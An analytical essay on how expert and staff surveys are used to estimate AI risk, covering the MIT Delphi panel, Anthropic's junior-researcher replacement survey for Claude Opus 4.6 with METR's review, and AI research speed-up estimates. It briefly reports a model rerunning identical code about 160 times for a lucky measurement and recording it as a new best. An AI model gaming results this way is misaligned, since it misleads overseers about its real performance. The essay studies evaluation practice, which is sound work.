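| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The team kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts' answers without meaning much to them. They concede that the experts may have imagined different policies, so a government can't tell which measures would lower the estimated probability from 21.5% to 12%. The biorisk panel's estimates, which fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, are easier to use because they refer to a particular package of measures.

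### What counts as catastrophic

A harm could reach the catastrophic level in any of ten ways. The scale's examples include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy.

A million deaths and $100 billion in damage are not equally bad, but Saeri and colleagues count both as "catastrophic". Treating them as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per life. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, which is more than $8 million per life. By his exchange rate, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" is about 80 times lower than the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level might not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after people testing the questionnaire pointed out that some risks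 already caused more damage than that each year.

An expert who puts a risk at 10% may be thinking of very expensive cybercrime or of mass death, and the published mean doesn't show which. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, 21% over five years, is about 4.6% a year, or about 15 times the biorisk panel's 0.3%. Part of this difference is also due to the definition, since the Delphi figure covers cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, and a large financial loss is enough to count. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the biorisk panel's is a median.

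The claim that such risks are "intolerable" comes from Saeri and colleagues, who did not ask the experts what level of risk would be tolerable. They write that "many risk-governance frameworks" would consider a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years intolerable, and cite two documents on American dam safety, one from the Bureau of Reclamation and one about the Army Corps of Engineers. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says "most established" instead of "many", and its summary attributes the demand for stronger controls to the experts. Elsewhere in the paper, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

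The verdict is convincing if the harm is mass death. A 10% chance of a million deaths in five years is an expected loss of 20,000 lives a year, and still 2,000 if the panel overestimated the probability tenfold. But if the experts mostly had a $100 billion loss in mind, rules about deaths from dam failures are a poor guide. A government might reasonably accept some chance of such a loss in exchange for AI's benefits, as it does with other technologies.

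### Means, points and small probabilities

The mean probability doesn't show how many experts expect a catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, one of the project's web pages, labels the figure as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic", but the experts spread points over the levels instead of choosing one. A mean of 21.5% could arise if every expert put 21.5 points on catastrophe, or if 21.5% of them were certain of it and the rest gave it no chance.

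The confidence interval gives a rough idea of where between these extremes the panel was. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If they all rated that risk, the standard deviation of their answers was approximately

$$\sqrt{120} \times \frac{26.4 - 16.9}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

The standard deviation would be 0 and 41 in the two extreme cases. Because no answer can be below zero, the standard deviation can exceed the mean only if some answers are very high, probably alongside many low ones. Calculated the same way, the standard deviation also exceeds the mean for the other three risks in the table. The typical expert therefore probably gave these risks a lower probability than the headline figure. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed most about severity in the tails, and that they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

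The response format may have raised the figures too. A probability of 0.04% a year is about 0.2% over five years, or a fifth of a point out of 100. Anyone who preferred whole points had to choose between giving catastrophe zero and giving it at least 1%. An expert with no firm view might also spread the points evenly, which gives catastrophe 20%. If just under half of a panel did that and everyone else said 1%, the mean would be 10%.

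There is a hint of such an effect in the results with mitigations, where all 24 means lie between 5% and about 12%. These means imply that toxic content is almost half as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks are, which is hard to believe. One participant wrote that catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely but gave it a small probability. Others gave catastrophe zero points, including an expert on discrimination who put 70 on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm. Organisers could measure the effect by giving half of a panel the 100 points and asking the other half for odds, such as 1 in 1,000.

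Asking directly for a yearly probability avoids the five boxes, but it doesn't make people good at telling 0.01% from 0.1%. Forecasters can become well calibrated around 30% or 70% through practice, but they get almost no corrective feedback on very small probabilities, because the events hardly ever happen whichever figure is right.

### Who joins a panel

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what the kind of people who join it believe. The confidence intervals account for chance differences between samples of such people, but not for who decided to take part. Suppose that half of all AI risk experts would put a risk at 2% and the other half at 15%, for a true average of 8.5%. If the more worried half is twice as likely to take part, self-selection will raise the panel's mean to about 10.7%, above the 10% line, however many people the organisers recruit.

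Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They defend using specialists by arguing that distinguishing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. This argument supports using the study to set priorities more than it supports using it as a source of probabilities. But even the priorities are uncertain, because the five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Different people also rated different risks. About 34 people rated environmental harm and about 120 others rated dangerous capabilities, so comparing the two risks partly means comparing the two groups.

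One question, put to all 272 experts on the panel, let them pick the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Specialists are apparently not always the most alarmed about their own field, though the two questions differ enough that other explanations are possible.

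The choice between specialists and superforecasters can matter more than the size of either group. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, both groups estimated the risk that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts their answers into yearly rates. Up to 2030, the rate was 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.18% for specialists. For 2030–2050, it was 0.06% for superforecasters and 0.35% for specialists. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers asked for these forecasts without written reasons because discussion might have spread dangerous information. The groups therefore had little chance to learn why they disagreed. In the 2025 biorisk study the groups gave similar answers, so a fixed correction would not account for the gap across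 studies.

Saeri and colleagues also defend their probabilities by writing that the panel's judgements are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That margin is generous, since a panel figure of 10% would agree with anything from 1% to 100%. The Metaculus question they cite also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion, and that death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs. They acknowledge that comparing their figures with forecasting tournaments is difficult for the same reason, and describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

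### What the panel could learn by 2030

The Delphi study gave its experts feedback in every round, but only from other experts. Saeri and colleagues did not present the severity figures as a consensus. They set consensus criteria only for the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and they write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" the disagreement about catastrophe.

Events up to September 2030, when the five-year horizon ends, will partly test these estimates. If the business-as-usual means are taken literally, the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level by then is at least 18 × 10% + 6 × 5%, or 2.1. This holds even if the risks are related, although one disaster could count as more than one risk. The significance of five years without a catastrophe depends much more on how the risks are related. If they were independent, the chance that none became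 catastrophic would be at most 11%. If they all tended to occur together, it could be as high as 78%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

A researcher in 2030 would also have to decide whether events such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust" had happened, and whether AI had caused them. Financial losses and deaths are easier to count, but even those forecasts assume that nobody takes further measures against AI risks. If governments act on the study's warnings, nobody will be able to test its business-as-usual forecasts directly.

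## Staff surveys on whether a Claude model can replace a junior researcher

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after concluding that the model could not do the job of a junior researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, five of whom had at first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher or was likely to within three months. The survey answers went to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which safeguards the model needed, whereas nobody had to act on the published estimates of ransomware losses or epidemics.

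### A threshold that the tests could no longer check

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links dangerous abilities to safeguards. A model crossed one of its thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. It also stresses that the model must work competently over long periods, and that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks is not enough.

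Anthropic has not directly measured whether a Claude model can replace a junior researcher. It could do so by giving a model the job for several months, but it wanted an answer before release. It therefore used tests that could rule the ability out but not confirm it. A model that fails tasks any junior researcher can do cannot replace one, but a model that passes may still be unable to manage a vague, week-long project.

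Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests.

| Task | Result | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program for AI chips | 190 times faster | 100 times |
| The same, with an experimental scaffold | 427 times faster | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Small research projects, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Writing a compiler, harder test cases | 66% passed | 90% |

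A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the chip program 300 times faster. The model exceeded that speedup only with the experimental scaffold. This suggested that a better scaffold could bring out abilities that did not appear with the usual one.

The survey had become more important as the automated tests became less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists a survey of internal use among its tests of autonomy. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, also lists a survey, but Anthropic based its conclusion on automated tests, in which the model stayed below the level at which the threshold would be hard to rule out. In November, Opus 4.5 roughly reached that level. Its *System Card* (2025) says Anthropic then also relied on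 a survey of 18 employees who used Claude heavily for programming, none of whom thought the model could fully automate a junior research or engineering job. Three months later, the survey was the primary evidence for Opus 4.6.

A wrong answer would have had limited immediate consequences. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a difficult judgement about the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 within days of the launch.

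In its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic made the larger claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was "very low", because Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. The survey was again the main evidence. A survey might be good enough to show that a model probably hasn't crossed a threshold but far too weak to show that the risk is very low.

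### Sixteen employees and five second thoughts

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Heavy users have the most experience with the model, but their jobs may be unusually easy to automate. Because the sample changed, the result is hard to compare with the earlier survey, in which nobody said yes.

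The first answers were as follows.

| First answer | Employees |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It said several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported that it did very little for their own work. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or were more pessimistic on reflection.

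The explanation is plausible. Someone who thinks a model can't manage a week's work even with help can't consistently think it could take over the job, and asking respondents what they meant is better than counting a misunderstanding as a forecast. The organisers of the ice-sheet panel similarly dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Anthropic also published the first answers in the system card. Without them, nobody outside the company could have questioned the final count.

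The employees' answers may also have differed because they work in different areas. Anthropic asked each respondent about an entry-level researcher in their own area. If the model could already replace a junior colleague in two of the 16 areas, two yes answers and fourteen no answers would all be correct. Averaging them into a single probability would hide how far automation had spread.

### One result, two sentences

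Anthropic's Risk Report summarised the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the survey's questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

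METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested that a more accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance that the model meets the threshold below 50%.

| What a reader learns about | Anthropic's sentence | METR's sentence |
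|---|---|---|
| The person who never directly answered | Counted as a no | Listed separately |
| The others' views | They did not believe it | They put the chance below 50% |
| The follow-up | Nothing | It happened |
| The first answers | Nothing | Nothing |

The word "believed" loses the most information. Neither someone who puts the chance at 45% nor someone who puts it at zero believes that the model meets the threshold, but the first person is nearly undecided. METR's version makes this clear but leaves out that almost a third of the panel first gave a different answer, so a reader might take the follow-up for a formality. A fuller summary would say that 11 employees first answered "unlikely" and five did not, and that after Anthropic contacted the five, four put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

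Anthropic's system card also reports that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, which seems to conflict with "none". The statements could both be true, since these respondents may have been thinking of scaffolding that nobody could build within three months. The survey questions were about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in the Risk Report. METR noted that this omission slightly overstated the result, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think larger ones would be.

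METR reviewed the Risk Report twice, once as written and once with the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second review leaves out the complaints about the missing answer and the missing word.

### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant weakness, because the true probability behind such an answer could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If $p_i$ is the probability that employee $i$ has in mind, fifteen answers of this kind establish only that

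$$0 \le \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} p_i < 0.5$$

The four made-up panels below would all have filled in the form identically.

| What the fifteen think | Average probability |
|---|---|
| All say 1% | 1% |
| Fourteen say 1%, one says 45% | 3.9% |
| Eight say 5%, seven say 45% | 23.7% |
| All say 49% | 49% |

The missing answer widens the range further. If the sixteenth employee was certain that the model met the threshold and the other fifteen each put the probability just under 50%, the average estimate would be about 53%.

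Whether this matters depends on the action point, the probability at which a company should treat the threshold as crossed. With an action point of 50%, the fifteen answers give Anthropic nearly all the information it needs. With an action point of 10%, Anthropic should take no action given the first two panels in the table, but should treat the threshold as crossed given the last two. The choice between a mean and a median decided the earlier example with five raters, but it doesn't arise here because the form didn't collect the numbers.

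When the system card came out, Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model meets the threshold should treat the threshold as met, because the policy was meant to rule the ability out, not just find it unlikely. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose.

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. If all fifteen respondents had chosen the new option, their average would have been below 1%, which would at least fit the claim of a very low risk. People are poor at telling 1% from 5%, so Anthropic should not read much into the exact figures. But Anthropic needs to know if anyone would answer 30%, and the original form did not distinguish such a person from someone who had ruled the ability out.

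### The wording and the follow-up

METR also found features of the survey that might have pushed employees towards answering no. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in, so they knew what depended on their answers. The replacement question was in a table introduced as being about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so they also knew which answer the organisers expected.

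METR rated the wording as a minor issue and thought it reasonable to mention the purpose. No one knows how much the wording affected the answers, and five people gave the unexpected answer anyway. Anthropic could find out by giving half of the next panel a neutrally worded version.

The follow-up is a more serious problem than METR's rating of "minor" suggests, because it corrects errors in only one direction. Suppose that 12 of 16 employees think replacement is unlikely and four think it is likely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is then 10 noes and 6 yeses. If the organisers contact only the six who said yes and clear up every misunderstanding, three of them switch, and the final count is 13 noes and 3 yeses. This is closer to the truth than the first count, but it is one yes short because nobody asked the person who had said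 no by mistake. Even a perfect follow-up of this kind can undercount the yeses, and it can never overcount them.

The survey is less reliable if the follow-up conversation itself changes people's answers. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries. Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had reminded people how important it was not to say yes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw clear potential for groupthink and professional and social pressure.

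The classical Delphi procedure also asks people with unusual answers to explain them, but anonymously. At Anthropic, the five who answered "likely" had to explain themselves to a colleague who knew their answers, and the system card mentions no follow-up with the eleven who answered "unlikely". A fairer follow-up would send everyone the same clarification and ask for a second private answer. Anthropic could also have checked the eleven's other answers for conflicts with "unlikely", as it checked the five's for conflicts with "likely".

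### How many yeses are too many?

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It expected a model that met the threshold to get many, across most or all of Anthropic's research areas. Mowshowitz asked whether more than one yes would have been enough to change the decision. Without a rule set in advance, the survey's organiser can see the answers before deciding which ones need clarifying and how many yeses are too many.

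The survey for Opus 4.5 counted as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if a majority of employees thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it made them less than three times as productive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this rule was far too lenient. He argued that if a quarter of the employees thought the model could do the job, that alone would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that they were right. With 18 people, a simple majority rule would have ruled out the threshold even if eight had said the model could do the job.

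A majority is a sensible rule for choosing between two answers when both mistakes are equally bad. Here the aim was to rule something out, so what matters is how often employees would say yes to a model that really meets the threshold. Let that share be $a$, and let $b$ be the share who would wrongly say yes to a model that doesn't meet it. If their answers are independent, $k$ yeses from 16 people multiply the odds that the model meets the threshold by

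$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right)^{16-k}$$

The table is based on the assumptions that there was a 5% chance before the survey that the model met the threshold, and that 10% of employees would wrongly say yes.

| Share who would say yes if the model met the threshold | Chance that it does, after 5 yeses | After no yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.0004% |
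| 30% | 45% | 0.09% |

Five yeses out of 16 are reassuring if the first model to cross the threshold would convince nearly everyone surveyed, but alarming if it would convince only half. Anthropic's expectation of "many affirmative responses" is closer to the first assumption. Mowshowitz doubted that the first such model would get many answers above 50%, which is closer to the second. Past surveys can't settle the question because, by Anthropic's account, no model had yet crossed the threshold.

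As the last column shows, the follow-up's reduction of the count from five to zero turns weak or even worrying evidence into overwhelming evidence, but only if the conversations corrected misunderstandings without talking anyone out of a correct answer. The figures are also too extreme, because colleagues who use the same tools and discuss the same model don't form independent opinions.

The sample of sixteen people is also small. If they were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, five yeses would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of the staff saying yes, and zero yeses would be consistent with up to about 21% saying yes. METR called the sample size a minor issue and recommended surveying more people, though this would not correct a mistake that most employees share.

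### Why METR still agreed

METR doubted that employees can answer the replacement question accurately. An earlier trial with software developers had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed how good it could become with better scaffolding. In the Opus 4.6 survey, employees based their answers partly on their use of versions that preceded the final model. METR advised Anthropic to report how long its respondents had used a model and in what form.

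It also found two gaps between the survey and the claim of very low risk. First, the survey covered only AI research, while the claim covered every field, including biology and weapons. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for the other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it. Second, a model could be dangerous without completely replacing a researcher. If AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress might speed up enormously even though every employee could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher.

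METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields by itself, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any of them. It also drew on examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it, both of which Anthropic had shared privately. Greenblatt similarly thought that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he relied heavily on evidence from outside the system card.

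The examples of mistakes are arguably better evidence than the votes. The threshold required full automation, so a model that regularly fails one kind of essential task falls short of it. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for entry-level staff. Such failures don't show what better scaffolding could achieve in three months, but other people can examine them, which they can't do with a vote of "unlikely".

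The three-month limit also made part of the survey checkable. By May 2026, Anthropic could have recorded whether anyone had turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher, and used the result as a calibration question for the next panel. If nobody had, that would have been only modest evidence against the three employees who answered "likely", because the question was whether it could be done, and perhaps nobody tried. It would still have been a better check on their answers than a conversation about what they had meant.

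METR's review was also limited, because Anthropic could veto its publication. In future reviews, METR hopes to restrict that power to removing sensitive information. In this case, Anthropic removed nothing and let METR publish the criticism.

### From 16 employees to one officer

By April 2026 Anthropic had changed both the threshold and the role of the survey. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The first condition is much harder to meet than replacing one junior researcher. The second covers the possibility, raised by METR, that AI might greatly speed up research without replacing the people who direct it.

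Anthropic still surveyed 18 employees about its next, more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of having one after three months of scaffolding work. This time the company published the answers unchanged. It said it had not held a clarifying dialogue but suspected that one would lower the numbers, as had happened with Opus 4.6.

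That suspicion is a weak reason to discount the answers. The earlier drop may have been partly due to the way Anthropic followed up, and the 18 employees were answering about a different model. Taken at face value, the answers are no longer reassuring about the old threshold. If the one employee was certain, the four meant 50%, and the other thirteen were somewhere below that, the average lies between 17% and 53%. Even the low end is above an action point of 10%. This result would have been difficult to explain under the old policy, but the ability it describes falls well short of the new policy's threshold.

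The experience of using Mythos Preview every day also replaced the survey as Anthropic's main evidence. From that experience, its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. The earthquake guidelines also let a single integrator weigh the evidence, but they require documented reasons and a review by other specialists.

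Anthropic published examples of the evidence behind the officer's judgement. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which a user caught four factual errors, some after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, it ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one as a new best. Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they can't show how often it fails. Outsiders can see from them what the company means when it writes that a model lacks judgement, which they couldn't learn from the survey's "no" answers.

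The company's next Risk Report, in August 2026, covered automated research among other risks. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", less confidently than before because its best tests had saturated. In February the rating had been "very low".

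According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment covers events up to 15 July. He adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

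## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace. The speed-up has not been measured, but Anthropic's researchers use Claude every day and often feel they have observed how much faster it makes them. Such impressions can be wrong. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

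### Speed on a task, output per worker and research progress

"Four times more productive" can refer to at least three quantities. *Speed on a task* compares how long one piece of work takes with and without AI. *Output per worker* compares how much useful work a person does in a week with and without AI. *Research progress* is the rate at which a company's models improve. People who programme much faster may get only a little more done, because they also spend time in meetings, reading papers and waiting for experiments.

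Suppose a researcher spends a share $f$ of the week on programming, and AI makes programming $s$ times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, output per worker rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f$ at 40% and $s$ at 10, the result is 1.56. Even instant programming would raise it only to 1.67.

Progress also depends on chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple model of this. If everyone at a company works $L$ times faster but has no more chips for experiments, he estimates that its algorithms improve $L^{0.55}$ times faster. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace rises by a factor of

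$$\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The table combines the two formulas for a researcher who spends 40% of the week programming.

| Speed of programming | Output per worker | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.09 times |
| 10 times | 1.56 times | 1.19 times |
| 100 times | 1.66 times | 1.21 times |

A researcher could truthfully report a tenfold speed-up while the company's models improved only 19% faster.

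The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement, and Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If everyone worked four times faster, progress would be 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, about 1.75 times with 0.55 and 2.1 times with 0.7. People who agree on how much faster staff work could therefore still disagree about whether progress has doubled.

The calculation also assumes that people do the same work with AI as without it, but AI leads them to do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours on essential work that AI can't speed up and 20 hours on extra analyses that would have taken 140 hours by hand. Doing all of that week's work without AI would take 160 hours, which gives a multiplier of 4. But if the analyses are worth only as much as 30 hours of essential work, the week's work is worth 50 hours instead of the usual 40, which gives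 a multiplier of 1.25.

Greenblatt prefers a definition he calls serial labour acceleration, which avoids this problem. It is the factor by which everyone would have to speed up without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR and describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

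The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. They had defined the tasks before the coin flips, so they couldn't look more productive with AI by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
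|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 times |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 times |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25 times |
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84 times |

Doing the work corrected the developers' average estimate by only four percentage points, which left it 39 points from the measured effect.

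The measured effect came from working times that the developers reported themselves, so they evidently knew roughly how long each task had taken. But they couldn't observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Each developer did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, roughly half of them with AI, and the two halves are hard to compare from memory. The developers may also have judged by effort, since directing an AI system can feel easier than writing code even when it takes longer.

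The trial had a narrow sample of sixteen people working on mature projects with strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers, but its finding about self-assessment is still relevant, because even with better models people can't see how long a task would have taken without AI.

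The developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). A single trial can't show that this factor stays the same for other people and tools, so using it to correct a reported speed-up of 4 times to 2.7, for example, could be wrong.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR tried to update the result, but many developers would no longer do tasks without AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, reports that METR came to believe AI's benefit to programmers was growing, but said it could no longer measure it reliably with this design. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR warned of selection effects in its February 2026 follow-up and called the results for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence".

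A study can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to half an hour but doesn't help with the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 12.5. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the researchers will measure no speedup.

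Bowley adds that new ways of working make time on a task harder to measure. A developer who starts an AI agent on one job and turns to another has no obvious number of hours to report for either. He doubts that a controlled experiment is still practical when everyone uses AI. A company could randomly assign developers its newest model or last year's, which they might accept more readily than working without AI, but this would measure only the gain from one model to the next.

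### From 2 times to 12 times in staff surveys

Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing multipliers. The median was about 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6, according to its system card, and the geometric mean was about 4 times for Mythos Preview, according to that model's card. The technology site The Decoder reports that the median for Mythos Preview was also 4 times in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model reported an average of about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

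As with the earlier panels, the result depends on which average is used. A thread about one of Anthropic's system cards, quoted by wunan on LessWrong, gives heavy users' median estimate as 2x and their mean as over 3x.

Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview without explaining what its staff had estimated. If the staff meant serial labour acceleration, his formula implies that AI progress was already about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Yet Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the reported figure. In Greenblatt's model, a 5.3-fold acceleration is enough for a doubling, and a 40-fold acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast. Either the staff were estimating something much weaker than serial labour acceleration, or Anthropic thought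 research was far harder to speed up than Greenblatt did.

His own best guess was 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for engineering work alone. He called this guess low-confidence, but thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. In his model, 1.55 times makes AI progress only about 18% faster. If the true value had been 4 times, his median forecast for the automation of programming would have fallen from four years away to about 1.3 years.

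He recommended surveying employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about AI forecasting, even though they wouldn't be a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about what the question means. But people who follow the same debates may share the same mistakes, and none of them can observe how the company would have done without AI.

Records of output do not depend on how fast people feel they are working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from this figure, assumed that a line of code was as useful as before, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He stated at the outset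 that others at METR disagreed.

The argument depends on how strictly other work limits research. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if programming had taken half of researchers' time and useful code always needed the same amount of other work, code output could at most double. An eightfold increase must therefore mean that researchers found ways to use more code for the same amount of other work, or that much of the new code was worth less. Another commenter described the second possibility, saying that his team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

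### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later examined progress itself, using data that outsiders don't have, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

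METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of headcount and code, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In its account of this access, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

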